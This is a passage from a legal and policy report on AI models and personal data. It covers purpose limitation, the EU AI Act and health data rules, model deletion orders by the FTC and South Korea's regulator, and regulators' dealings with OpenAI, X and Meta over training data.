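Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to protect everyone on whom a model might be used. In their German article, they therefore argue that a body under democratic control should decide which purposes are acceptable, rather than the company or the people in the training data. They compare the problem to environmental law, which restricts dangerous activities before anyone has been harmed.

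Their proposal gives developers the following duties:

1. Before training, trace where the data came from and check that its original purpose allows the new model. This applies even if the data is now anonymous.
2. Assess how others might reuse the model, including in ways the developer doesn't intend.
3. If the assessment reveals high-risk uses, register the model with a central authority, which lists it in a public database.
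4. Before publishing the weights of a registered model, wait for the authority's permission. The authority may instead require hosted access, in which outsiders send queries to a model on the developer's servers and never receive the file.

The second duty matters most for the hospital. Although its researchers only wanted to help patients, they would have to consider how insurers and employers might use the model before training it. They would probably have to register the model. Other clinics could then use it through hosted access, which the hospital could refuse to an insurer.

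Some details remain open, including when a developer must state the purpose and how precisely. The two rules also seem stricter in some versions than in others. In the original paper, a model may serve only the purposes for which the data was collected, whereas on Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's project page, the purpose of collection need only be compatible with the purpose of training. They acknowledge that they have not settled this. They are wary of borrowing the factors in Article 6(4), which they consider much too vague, and prefer explicit lists of allowed and forbidden purposes. In a more recent talk, they said the next things to work out were the criteria for registering models and a link to the database under the AI Act.

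### General models and hidden reuse

One objection to purpose limits is that many models have no single purpose. Roemmich describes a "regulatory paradox" in which law premised on stable contexts and limited purposes must govern systems whose function is to go beyond them. Roemmich does not conclude that purpose limits are obsolete, and notes that privacy and AI rules still require them.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept the conflict and resolve it in favour of the limits. For general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, they propose a list of permitted purposes, users and contexts, drawn up through a democratic process. They would not allow models with open-ended purposes.

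This answer is consistent, but a short list of permitted uses would rule out many harmless ones, because people use language models for many things that no legislature would have thought to list. A list long enough to include them would start to resemble the CNIL's list of capabilities, which excludes very little. The proposal still needs the list, because the first rule on its own would barely restrict models trained on web data. A developer that scrapes the web decides for itself why it is collecting the data, and if it writes "to train a general-purpose model", every later use is in line with the purpose of collection.

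Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier quote an older objection from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. She argues that large datasets are valuable because they reveal patterns nobody predicted, so it makes little sense to demand a purpose before anyone has looked at the data. They reply that basic research could be a valid purpose. Researchers could explore freely, and a new review would be necessary only when someone wanted to put the resulting model into practice. This works well for a university hospital but is harder to apply to a company that releases the results of its research as a product a few weeks later.

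In practice, reuse is hard to detect, especially when the model is part of a larger system like the insurer's scoring routine. In the German article's example, an employer takes a model that estimates the risk of hepatitis B from social media activity and builds it into a system that decides whom to invite to an interview. The employer can easily hide the model's use, and a rejected applicant has almost no chance of proving it.

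Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier see this as a reason to regulate the transfer of models, since it is too late by the time a model reaches an applicant. Registration and hosted access would help with developers who follow the rules, but would do little about a file that has already leaked or that someone published years ago. A database would record what that model was for, but not who is running it.

The duty to trace data is more useful here because it puts the burden of proof on the employer. An applicant would no longer need to show that the employer had reused a medical model. An inspector could ask the employer where its model and training data came from, and act if there were no records. A dishonest employer could still forge records, but that is riskier than saying nothing.

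### The AI Act

The AI Act also uses the idea of purpose, but starts from the product. Its "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends for a system, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider can choose this purpose regardless of what the people in the training data agreed to. Article 10 comes closest to connecting the intended purpose with the purpose of collection. It requires providers of high-risk systems to have data governance practices that cover the origin of their data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. As Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier pointed out when the Act was still a draft, this is a duty of transparency. It does not require the intended purpose to be compatible with the original one.

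Article 25 deals with changes of purpose. Suppose the hospital has put its diagnostic tool into service as a system that does not count as high-risk, and the insurer adapts it to price health insurance. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk uses, so this change of purpose would make the insurer the provider of a high-risk system. The insurer would take on the provider's duties, including managing risks, keeping technical documentation and assessing whether the system conforms to the Act. Before using the system, it would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

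The hospital would no longer be the provider of the adapted system. It would normally have to give the insurer the information it needs to comply, unless the hospital had clearly specified in advance that nobody should turn its tool into a high-risk system. That would let the hospital withhold its help, but the Act does not let it forbid the use.

Article 25 makes the insurer responsible for the new purpose, whether or not that purpose fits the old one. If the insurer meets its duties, the AI Act allows the new use unless it is one of the few practices the Act bans outright. The Act does not treat the sale of the weights as a risk in itself. The Act entered into force in 2024, but neither Article 25 nor the duties for high-risk systems apply yet.

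### Health data

The *European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025) comes much closer to what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want. It lets researchers, companies and public bodies apply to use health data from hospitals and other holders across the EU. A public body grants a permit for a particular purpose, which must be listed in Article 53. The listed purposes include scientific research in health and care, including training and testing algorithms as part of that research.

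Article 54 prohibits using data obtained under the scheme to exclude people from insurance, raise their premiums, make them worse job offers, carry out advertising or develop harmful products. These prohibitions also cover anonymised data, so they would apply where the GDPR does not. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's German article, written while the regulation was still a proposal, cites it as evidence that their own idea is not radical.

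The insurer could not lawfully get a permit to use psychiatric recordings to train a model for screening customers. The law is less clear if a research group obtains the recordings properly, trains a diagnostic model and then sells it to the insurer. Users of the scheme work in a secure computing environment and may take only non-personal data out of it, so anonymous weights could presumably leave. The regulation does not state that a model trained on health data is itself health data, or that the prohibitions still apply to the model after it is sold. An authority could argue that the insurer is discriminating on the basis of data obtained under the permit, but the insurer would answer that it has never seen that data.

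The prohibitions also bind only those who obtain data through the scheme, so they do not cover a hospital that sells its own model under a private contract. Most of the rules on secondary use do not apply until March 2029.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, coded data would no longer be personal data for an organisation that has no means of re-identifying the people in it.

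The new definition could have widened the gap in the EDPB's third scenario by making it easier for a buyer with no means of identifying anyone to treat a model as outside the GDPR. In their position, the member states dropped that change but kept the provision on legitimate interests. That provision concerns only the legal basis, so a developer that relied on it would still have to specify a purpose.

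The Commission also proposed to amend purpose limitation itself. Further processing for scientific research would count as compatible with the original purpose regardless of the factors in Article 6(4), and research could qualify even if it also served a commercial interest. The hospital that wanted to train a model on old consultations could then skip the assessment in the table above, but it would still have to apply the safeguards for research. A software company with a similar plan might well try to classify its product development as research.

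None of this was law in December 2026. The European Parliament still had to agree on its position and then negotiate a common text with the member states. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal.

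## When have regulators had a trained model destroyed?

A company that trained a model on personal data it had no right to use can obey an order to delete the data and still keep the model. A model deletion order, also known as algorithmic disgorgement, requires the company to destroy both. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, issued the first such order in 2019 and has since issued at least nine more. South Korea's privacy commission issued one in 2025.

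### Why the FTC adopted the remedy

In September 2019, the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, dissented, arguing in part that the data had made YouTube's prediction algorithm more valuable and a fine would not reverse that. Less than three months later, the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy its algorithms along with its data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces how the remedy spread from there.

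Another commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, said the reason for this remedy is that companies should not profit from data they collect illegally or from any algorithm they develop with it. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* makes the same argument about a later case.

A large enough fine could take away the same gains, but the FTC would have to work out what the model was worth, and it can't impose a fine for many first offences. A fine for past conduct also doesn't stop the company from using the model afterwards.

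The United States has no general privacy law, so the FTC can't enforce purpose limitation directly. But it can act against deception, and collecting data for one stated purpose and using it for another is often deceptive. It also enforces a law that requires parental consent for collecting young children's data online. The table lists four of its cases.

| Case | What people had been told | What the company did | What it had to destroy |
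|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | It would not collect identifiable information from Facebook users | Collected it anyway and trained algorithms to target political and commercial advertisements | The data, and any algorithms or other work product that came from it "in whole or in part" |
| Everalbum (2021) | Users of its photo storage app could control the use of face recognition, and closing an account deleted their photos | Trained face recognition on users' photos and kept the photos of people who had left | The photos of people who had left, numerical descriptions of users' faces, and any models developed even partly with the data |
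| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its app Kurbo (2022) | The app would help children manage their weight | Collected children's data without valid parental consent | The data, and any models developed even partly with it |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Nothing: the pharmacy chain did not tell customers that it used face recognition in its stores | Compared shoppers' faces with images of suspected criminals and misidentified some of them | The photos and videos, and any data, models or algorithms derived even partly from them |

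The FTC's complaints give few details about the models, so it is hard to tell what models WW had trained, if any. The companies supplied most of the proof that they had complied. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models and confirm this in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. The WW order used nearly the same language. A sworn statement makes lying risky, but it can't account for a copy the company has lost track of.

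Rite Aid also had to direct third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. Unlike in the other cases, the main harm came from using the system on shoppers, and staff wrongly treated some of them as thieves. The FTC therefore also banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The ban probably protected shoppers more than the deletion did, because without it Rite Aid could have bought another system.

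The FTC has not always required companies to destroy models. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from Alexa devices and training speech recognition on them. Amazon could keep its existing models, but once the law required it to delete a recording, it could not use that recording to build or improve models. The FTC's order that year against Ring, a maker of home cameras, did require the company to delete models, except where deletion was "technically infeasible".

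### OkCupid and Clarifai

In 2014 Clarifai, which sells facial recognition, asked the dating site OkCupid for user photos. OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, gave the company access to nearly three million photos, along with location and other data, and placed no contractual limits on their use. OkCupid's privacy policy allowed sharing with service providers, business partners and companies in the same corporate group. OkCupid promised to inform users and let them opt out before it shared their data with anyone else. The FTC, whose announcement does not name Clarifai, alleged that the recipient was none of these and that OkCupid never told its users.

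The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match in March 2026. The settlement bars both companies from misrepresenting how or for what purpose they collect, use, share or delete personal data. The announcement does not mention any requirement to delete data or models.

According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the OKCupid user photos. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them.

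This deletion came soon after the settlement, but no model deletion order required it. The settlement did not bind Clarifai, and the FTC did not accuse the company of wrongdoing, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) also reports. Clarifai therefore acted voluntarily, although it was under pressure from a member of Congress and had seen the FTC act against the company that supplied the photos.

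Trahan called it a step in the right direction but said the FTC should never have settled for less. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. If it trained the first ones in 2014, it could have used them for more than a decade, and they were probably obsolete by the time it deleted them. Clarifai told Trahan's office that it had not shared the photos with third parties, but that does not rule out its having given a customer a copy of a model.

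### Kakao Pay and Alipay

The South Korean case also began with one company passing its users' data to another, but there the regulator acted against the recipient's model as well.

Kakao Pay is a mobile payment service that users can link to Apple's App Store. Apple had hired Alipay, a Chinese payment company, to connect payment methods to the store. Alipay also calculated an NSF ("non-sufficient funds") score for each Kakao Pay customer, an estimate of whether they would have enough money to cover their purchases. Apple used the scores to decide whether to approve payments and whether to bill purchases one at a time or in batches.

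According to South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2025), Kakao Pay sent Alipay data on its users three times between April and July 2018 so that Alipay could build the scoring model. The 24 types of data included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and how often people had topped up, paid or transferred money in the past week. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, covering about 40 million people in total. Alipay used it to calculate scores and update the model. The data covered all Kakao Pay users, including those who never used Apple's services.

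In January 2025 the PIPC fined Kakao Pay about 5.97 billion won ($4.2 million) for sending the data abroad without consent. It fined Apple about 2.4 billion won for not telling users that Alipay was processing their data. It ordered Alipay to destroy the model for calculating the scores, but did not fine it. The commission reasoned that destroying the model would address the root cause of the violations, because Alipay had built it on unlawfully provided data. Lee and Swift (2025), in *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case*, call this a rare cross-border enforcement move.

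Kakao Pay sued to overturn the sanctions against it and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court on 11 June 2026. Its users had agreed to the use of their data for identification, authentication and billing. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the court held this was not specific and clear consent to the transfer or to the calculation of NSF scores. The court's reasoning is close to the reasoning behind purpose limitation.

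According to 박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인]카카오페이 판결 후폭풍…금융권 위수탁 관행 흔들린다*, the court also treated the 24 types of data and the score as conceptually separate but in substance the same information. This supports the argument that data protection law should also cover what a company makes from personal data. But the reasoning doesn't automatically extend to the model, because a score describes one customer, while the model's weights describe patterns across millions of customers.

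Kakao Pay appealed on 24 June 2026. *카카오페이 "알리페이 제공은 업무 위탁"…과징금 59억 판결에 항소* (손, 2026) reports that the company argues Alipay was its contractor and the transfer was ordinary outsourcing. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*, the court saw Alipay as working for Apple, which made the transfer a disclosure to a third party. The lawsuit concerns only Kakao Pay's sanctions, but if the company wins, the order against Alipay will be harder to justify because it depends on the transfer having been unlawful.

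It is not clear whether Alipay has destroyed the model. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) reports PIPC figures on the 108 orders, recommendations and publication requirements due in the first half of 2025. For 103 of them, the recipients had either complied or submitted plans to comply. Because that total includes plans, it does not confirm that Alipay deleted the model, and a Korean regulator may find it difficult to check servers in another country.

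### The power to order erasure in the EU

Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion (paragraphs 113 to 116), regulators can order a model erased only as a last resort, when erasing just the unlawfully processed data is not possible, and the order must be proportionate. The FTC's usual wording lacks these limits.

In deciding what is proportionate, the authority may consider:

- the risks to the people in the data;
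- the gravity of the infringement;
- the volume of personal data involved;
- whether the measure is technically and financially feasible;
- whether the developer can put things right in another way, such as by retraining.

Suppose the hospital had valid consent for 1,960 of its 2,000 recordings and had used the other 40 without permission. It could afford to retrain its small speech model on the 1,960, so an authority would have little reason to make it give up the diagnostic tool. The same factors would make it much harder for Alipay to keep its model. Every Kakao Pay record used to train it came from an unlawful transfer, so Alipay would have no lawful Kakao Pay data to retrain on. Tens of millions of people were also affected.

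An anonymous model contains no personal data to erase. The authority could still argue that destroying the model is a proportionate response to the unlawful training, but the developer could answer that the regulation does not apply to it. The opinion does not clearly resolve this.

European authorities have made little use of the power to order a model destroyed. According to IAPP's 2025 commentary *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, they had so far focused on the underlying data. In 2022, for example, Italy's authority ordered Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from photos on the web, to delete the data of people in Italy, including their biometric data, but not the model that had analysed their faces. Orders against chatbot developers raise further questions because their models draw on data from many sources.

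### When deletion is excessive

Wilf-Townsend supports model deletion in some cases but objects to the phrase "in whole or in part". He calls the result a "no bad bytes" rule, which requires the entire model to be destroyed if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. He calculates that the complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using them had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy a model that could write code and translate almost as well without them.

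The comparison with disgorgement also fails here. Disgorgement takes the profit a wrongdoer made from the wrong, and a claimant must give at least a reasonable estimate of that profit. Deleting GPT-4 over a single book would take away far more value than the book had added.

Wilf-Townsend suggests that courts and agencies first estimate what the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. A rough estimate is often enough. If most of the value comes from that data, as it probably did for Cambridge Analytica, deletion is likely appropriate. Otherwise, the decision should depend on several other factors.

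A court deciding whether to order a model destroyed should consider whether the company knew it was breaking the law. A developer that relied in good faith on a supplier's assurances deserves more leniency than one that ignored repeated warnings. The court should also weigh the harm from keeping the model against the harm from destroying it, including harm to people outside the case, such as patients who depend on a medical model. Finally, it should ask whether a less drastic measure would work. It could order output filters, further training to change the model's responses, or unlearning, although Wilf-Townsend notes that current unlearning methods have significant flaws.

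He compares the problem to that of a builder who unknowingly puts part of a building on a neighbour's land. Judges have usually let the building stand and made the builder pay compensation when the intrusion was small and removing it would have been very expensive. They are likely to be less sympathetic to a builder who knew where the boundary was.

This approach has a weakness when the harm is to privacy. One patient's recording adds almost nothing to the value of a model trained on 2,000, so a test based on value will rarely favour any single patient, even though an attacker might be able to extract her details. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a court could order deletion in such a case if there were no other way to prevent the harm, and that small harms to many people can add up. The estimate of value is therefore useful mainly for judging what the company gained, and is a poor measure of the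 risk to the people in the data.

Supporters of strict deletion see its severity as an advantage. Large technology companies have paid heavy fines and carried on, but the loss of a valuable model is harder to treat as a routine expense. A strict rule also gives developers a reason to check where their data came from before training. And because regulators catch only some offenders, breaking the law remains profitable on average if the penalty only cancels the gains of those who are caught.

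Deleting a model may not take away what a company gained by using data unlawfully. Suppose a company spends $1 million building a model with unlawful data and earns $2 million a year from it. If a regulator orders deletion after three years, the company keeps a $5 million profit. Deletion takes away only future earnings, which may be small for an old model and large for a new one. The same order could therefore be too mild for a facial recognition company with a ten-year-old model and ruinous for a chatbot developer that included one unlawfully used blog post in a new model's training data.

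The deterrence argument is convincing when a company built its model around data it knew it should not have. It is much weaker when a company included the data by accident, because a developer that cannot check every document among trillions of tokens can't avoid the penalty by taking reasonable care. Wilf-Townsend's approach seems better for those cases, provided that regulators also impose fines large enough to take away past profits.

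The *New York Times* has asked a US court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that incorporate its articles. Private lawsuits like this make the question of excessive remedies more urgent, because a regulator can choose not to use one, while a private claimant has a strong incentive to threaten one to get a bigger settlement. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no US court had ruled on model deletion, and the FTC's orders had come mostly from settlements.

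### What an order leaves in place

A deletion order normally binds only the company it names. If that company has published the weights, other people can keep their copies. Wilf-Townsend notes that an order against Meta, for example, would not cover the millions of copies of its Llama models that others hold. Requiring a company to contact recipients, as Rite Aid had to, helps only if the company knows who they are.

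Deleting a model can also leave models derived from it intact. A company can use its first model to generate or label training data for a second, which may be trained without any of the original photos or payment records. The phrase "in whole or in part" seems broad enough to cover the second model if the same company owns it, but a regulator would have to know that it exists. A customer's fine-tuned copy of the first model is outside the order unless the regulator also takes action against the customer.

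The developers also remember what they learned. Alipay's engineers may know which payment habits best predict an empty account, how much data the model needed and which designs failed. With lawfully collected data, they could build a replacement faster than a competitor starting from nothing. Such knowledge rarely contains personal data, so data protection law gives regulators little reason to pursue it, even though the company gained it through unlawful processing.

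These orders also don't help much when a company trains a model lawfully and someone else later puts it to a new use. All the cases here except Rite Aid's began with data that a company had improperly collected, kept or passed on. The hospital had its patients' consent, so neither the FTC's reasoning nor the PIPC's would justify destroying its model after the sale to the insurer. The applicants would need something closer to Rite Aid's five-year ban, which restricted the company's use of facial recognition regardless of the data a new system was trained on.

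## What have regulators required of companies that train large language models?

In May 2026 four Canadian privacy regulators published a recommendation that OpenAI "untrain" the models behind ChatGPT, so that they no longer used personal information the company had collected without consent. OpenAI said this was not feasible. The federal regulator accepted other measures, and none of the four ordered OpenAI to destroy a model.

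Regulators and courts in Italy, Ireland and Germany have also dealt with developers of large language models. Their decisions can affect the data a company has collected, its existing models, its future models, and the information its products give users, but so far existing models have changed the least.

### The Canadian findings on OpenAI

The case began in April 2023, when someone complained that OpenAI had used their personal information without consent. A month later the federal regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, replaced that case with a joint investigation involving the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four regulators examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT at the time.

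In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the regulators accepted that developing and running ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose. OpenAI had described its purposes as training models, improving its services and developing new ones, a description that France's CNIL would probably find too vague. The Canadian regulators objected instead to how much data OpenAI had collected, which they concluded went well beyond what was necessary and proportionate. The text came from social media, discussion forums and websites aimed at children, and included medical details and political opinions.

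The regulators gave more weight to people's original purpose in posting the information when they considered consent. Canadian privacy laws waive consent for some "publicly available" information, but most web pages do not qualify. One reason the regulators gave is that OpenAI used the information for a purpose unrelated to the original one. They applied similar reasoning to licensed datasets, which OpenAI said made up less than 1% of its pretraining data. Before OpenAI receives personal information from a licensor for a new purpose, it must make sure that the people it concerns had a choice.

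OpenAI argued that people who put information on the open web had given implied consent. The regulators disagreed, because much of the information was sensitive and few people could have expected a company to train a chatbot on it. They accepted that OpenAI needed some users' chats for training, but the federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators said it should have asked those users for express consent.

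The table compares the main joint recommendations with OpenAI's response.

| | What the regulators recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Stop collecting from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and forums; adopt a retention policy | Adopted a retention policy, but still collects and keeps unfiltered web data |
| Existing models | Untrain them, or demonstrate why this is impossible | Said untraining was not feasible; retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025 |
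| Future models | Train only on personal information for which it has valid consent | Masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers of private individuals before training |
| Outputs | Measure how accurate statements about people are, and link to sources | Published accuracy tests; ChatGPT links to sources when it searches the web |

### Why OpenAI retired the models instead of untraining them

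OpenAI told the regulators that it could not isolate the influence of one piece of data, because each training step depends on all the earlier ones. It also keeps no record of which data changed which weights.

OpenAI also said that its models do not contain or store copies of the information they learned from. That claim is too strong, since researchers have extracted training data from ChatGPT. Even if one person's influence on the weights cannot be isolated, it may still be possible to extract her phone number from them.

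Canada's federal regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, accepted the retirement of the two models as a substitute for untraining them. According to its *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), retiring them effectively ended OpenAI's overbroad use of personal information to train ChatGPT models. OpenAI confirmed that it had not used either model as the base for its current ones, though these could still have been trained on text that the old models wrote. OpenAI's commitments do not include deleting the old weights.

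This was a small burden for OpenAI, which had taken GPT-4 out of service a year before the regulators published their findings and had newer models to replace it. Still, retiring models can slowly remove the influence of a person's data. If OpenAI filters her data out of later training runs, it stops influencing ChatGPT once the last of the older models is gone. GPT-3.5 lasted about 20 months after ChatGPT's launch, and GPT-4 about 25 months after its own release. This only works for models that stay on the developer's servers, because nobody can withdraw a model file once it has been published.

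It also depends on the filter. OpenAI told the regulators that its new masking tool found 98–99% of the personal information in a public test set, and wrongly flagged other text 3–6% of the time. The test set is synthetic, and OpenAI had first fine-tuned the tool on a small part of it, so the tool may do worse on real web pages. Even at that rate, a filter that missed 1–2% of the about 12.6 million email addresses in The Pile, the public training collection mentioned earlier, would leave between 126,000 and 252,000. Masking a name also leaves the rest of the text, and an unusual story can identify someone without a name.

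The regulators could not check these figures against OpenAI's systems because OpenAI refused them access for security, confidentiality and operational reasons. They tested ChatGPT as users but relied on OpenAI's own evaluations of the new tool.

### Four regulators, three conclusions

The federal regulator considered every issue "conditionally resolved", meaning the complaint was justified but OpenAI's new measures and promises were enough. It reasoned that people now know more about chatbots and are more likely to expect companies to train them on public web pages. Since the filter also removes much of the sensitive information, OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models. The federal regulator can only make recommendations, so it could not order anything stricter.

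British Columbia and Alberta reached a different conclusion because their statutes specify when consent is valid without being express. Usually the person must have voluntarily given the information to the organisation for that purpose. Otherwise the organisation must notify her and give her a reasonable chance to decline. Even with better filters, someone whose old forum post a crawler copied has not given OpenAI anything, and OpenAI has not notified her. The two regulators concluded that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent for scraped data and could not obtain it, so they left the issue unresolved. They can issue orders, but chose to join the recommendations and monitor OpenAI's progress. They also declined to rule on later models.

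Quebec's regulator left consent and retention unresolved. It rejected OpenAI's argument that training fell under an exemption for journalistic material, reasoning that a model that predicts likely words is not designed to give a fair and accurate account of events. It also recommended that OpenAI leave users' chats out of training unless the users opt in.

Under the federal approach, people's expectation that companies will train models on their posts now helps OpenAI claim implied consent, even though people expect this partly because OpenAI and others did so without asking. But the stricter reading seems to leave no lawful way to train on most of the web in British Columbia or Alberta, however well a company filters the data. Neither province has yet tried to enforce that result.

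The regulators also disagreed about keeping the raw data. OpenAI originally had no retention schedule for the pages it scraped, and said it needed them to repeat experiments, audit its models and improve its filters. It now moves datasets it no longer needs for training to a locked archive. The federal regulator accepted this for future datasets that OpenAI collects lawfully, but it is unclear what will happen to the old ones. Quebec's regulator wants OpenAI either to tell users specifically about the archive or to destroy or anonymise the information once it has served its purpose.

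Like the hospital's recordings, the archive would be useful for retraining a model without one person's data. But OpenAI isn't keeping it for that purpose, and it is also a target for thieves.

### How a developer answers an erasure request

Canadian privacy laws let people withdraw consent, and they require organisations to get rid of information they no longer need. Together, these rules can have a similar effect to a general right to demand deletion, which the laws don't provide. OpenAI accepts deletion requests from people whether or not they use ChatGPT.

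Suppose a woman once wrote about her depression on a public forum under her own name, and now asks OpenAI to delete the information. As OpenAI described its procedure to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, it would do the following:

1. Check that the information relates to her and nobody else, typically through an email address or phone number. If she has a common name and the post contains neither, the request will probably fail here.
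2. Check whether ChatGPT actually outputs the information.
3. Weigh her privacy against public access to information. OpenAI may refuse requests from public figures, whom it generally identifies by whether they have a Wikipedia page.
4. If it grants the request, add identifying details such as her name to a blocklist. Filters then stop ChatGPT from answering questions about her or displaying those details, and OpenAI leaves the details out of future training runs.

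If the information is wrong, OpenAI may instead try to correct the model by fine-tuning it, or make ChatGPT search the web before answering questions about the person. For public figures, OpenAI can now block a single detail, such as a home address, and leave the rest available.

When a deletion request succeeds under this procedure, OpenAI suppresses the relevant output and makes a promise about later models. It does not change the current model's weights, and the steps it described do not include deleting the forum post from the raw data.

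The regulators found this inadequate for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had collected the information without valid consent, yet it could not show how many requests passed the identity check. The federal regulator later accepted the procedure, given the technical difficulties and the new filter. When it discussed requests for access to training data, it also suggested that information OpenAI cannot link to one individual may not be that individual's personal information. That doesn't follow, because a woman's colleagues could recognise her from the post even if OpenAI cannot tell which of several women wrote it.

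A blocklist has practical limits too. A user could ask about "the nurse who wrote about her depression on that forum" without naming her. If OpenAI blocks a common name, it may also block harmless answers about other people who share it. OpenAI has also published the weights of some models, such as gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can run without ChatGPT's filters.

Errors about people are a related problem. OpenAI admitted that it had never measured how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were at describing individuals. It later tested some newer models, without web access, on questions about people, and they answered 41% correctly on average. OpenAI reports much lower error rates for GPT-5 on different tests. A wrong statement about someone may not come from any record of her. In that case there is nothing in the training data to delete, and only changing the model or its outputs can help.

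### Italy's fine and its annulment

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April, on condition that OpenAI take several steps, including letting people have false information about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. The ban interrupted the service in Italy, but OpenAI did not have to retrain the model before restoring the service.

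In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. It found, among other breaches, that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before starting. The penalties did not require OpenAI to delete training data or change its models.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court of first instance, annulled the decision and both its penalties on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across borders deals mainly with the authority of the member state where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT. It later set up an Irish subsidiary, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised on 15 February 2024, less than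 three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, and that it had sent Ireland its files on the continuing ones. The court rejected the distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if nobody has issued a final decision. According to the opinion, such situations "mainly" involve continuing breaches, but the court reasoned that "mainly" does not exclude completed ones.

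According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI's training was lawful, and Ireland could in principle pursue the same breaches. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors".

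In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholars Christakis and Monga find the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warn of an enforcement gap when a product launches. A developer could release a chatbot across Europe without an office there, wait for an authority to investigate, and then open a subsidiary elsewhere. The new authority would have to take over the case midway, perhaps after the developer had replaced the model. They think the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the question.

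### Ireland, X and Grok

In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order to restrict the social network X's use of European users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X had turned this use on by default. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. It made that commitment permanent in September, and the authority ended the case.

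The agreement kept those posts out of further training without a ruling on whether X had broken the law. The publicly announced terms covered the posts but not any model X had already trained on them. The authority then asked the EDPB for general guidance, which led to the 2024 opinion on AI models.

In April 2025 the Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. An inquiry takes much longer than an urgent application, but it can end in a fine or an order about the model itself. The urgent application was better suited to stopping the training while it was under way.

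### Cologne's refusal to stop Meta

In Germany, a consumer organisation tried to stop training before it began. Meta planned to start training its AI on 27 May 2025, using the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. It had postponed a similar plan in 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May.

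After a summary examination, the court held that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. It did not see a less intrusive way to train the model equally well. It also gave weight to Meta's safeguards. Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could already find, and would leave out direct identifiers such as email addresses. Users could object or make their posts private before the training began.

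The deadline mattered because Meta could easily leave a user's posts out of a dataset in May but could not easily remove their influence from a finished model in July. A later objection would protect the user only against future training. People without an account were worse off, because users' posts might mention their illnesses or politics but Meta's notices went to its users. The court reasoned, drawing on an EU Court of Justice ruling about search engines, that the GDPR's prohibition takes effect for such sensitive data about third parties once the person concerned asks for removal.

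### What the EDPB's draft guidelines say about deletion

The EDPB relies on the same search engine ruling in its 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping. In that case, *GC and Others* (2019), people wanted Google to remove links to pages with sensitive information about them. The court held that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applied to Google, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google had to respond when someone asked it to remove a link, but did not have to screen the whole web in advance.

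According to the draft, this reasoning can apply to a developer that collects sensitive data without meaning to. The developer must show that its processing is relevantly similar to a search engine's, that the sensitive data is incidental, and that it could not reliably have detected that data beforehand. Paragraph 74 lists what the developer must then do at each stage:

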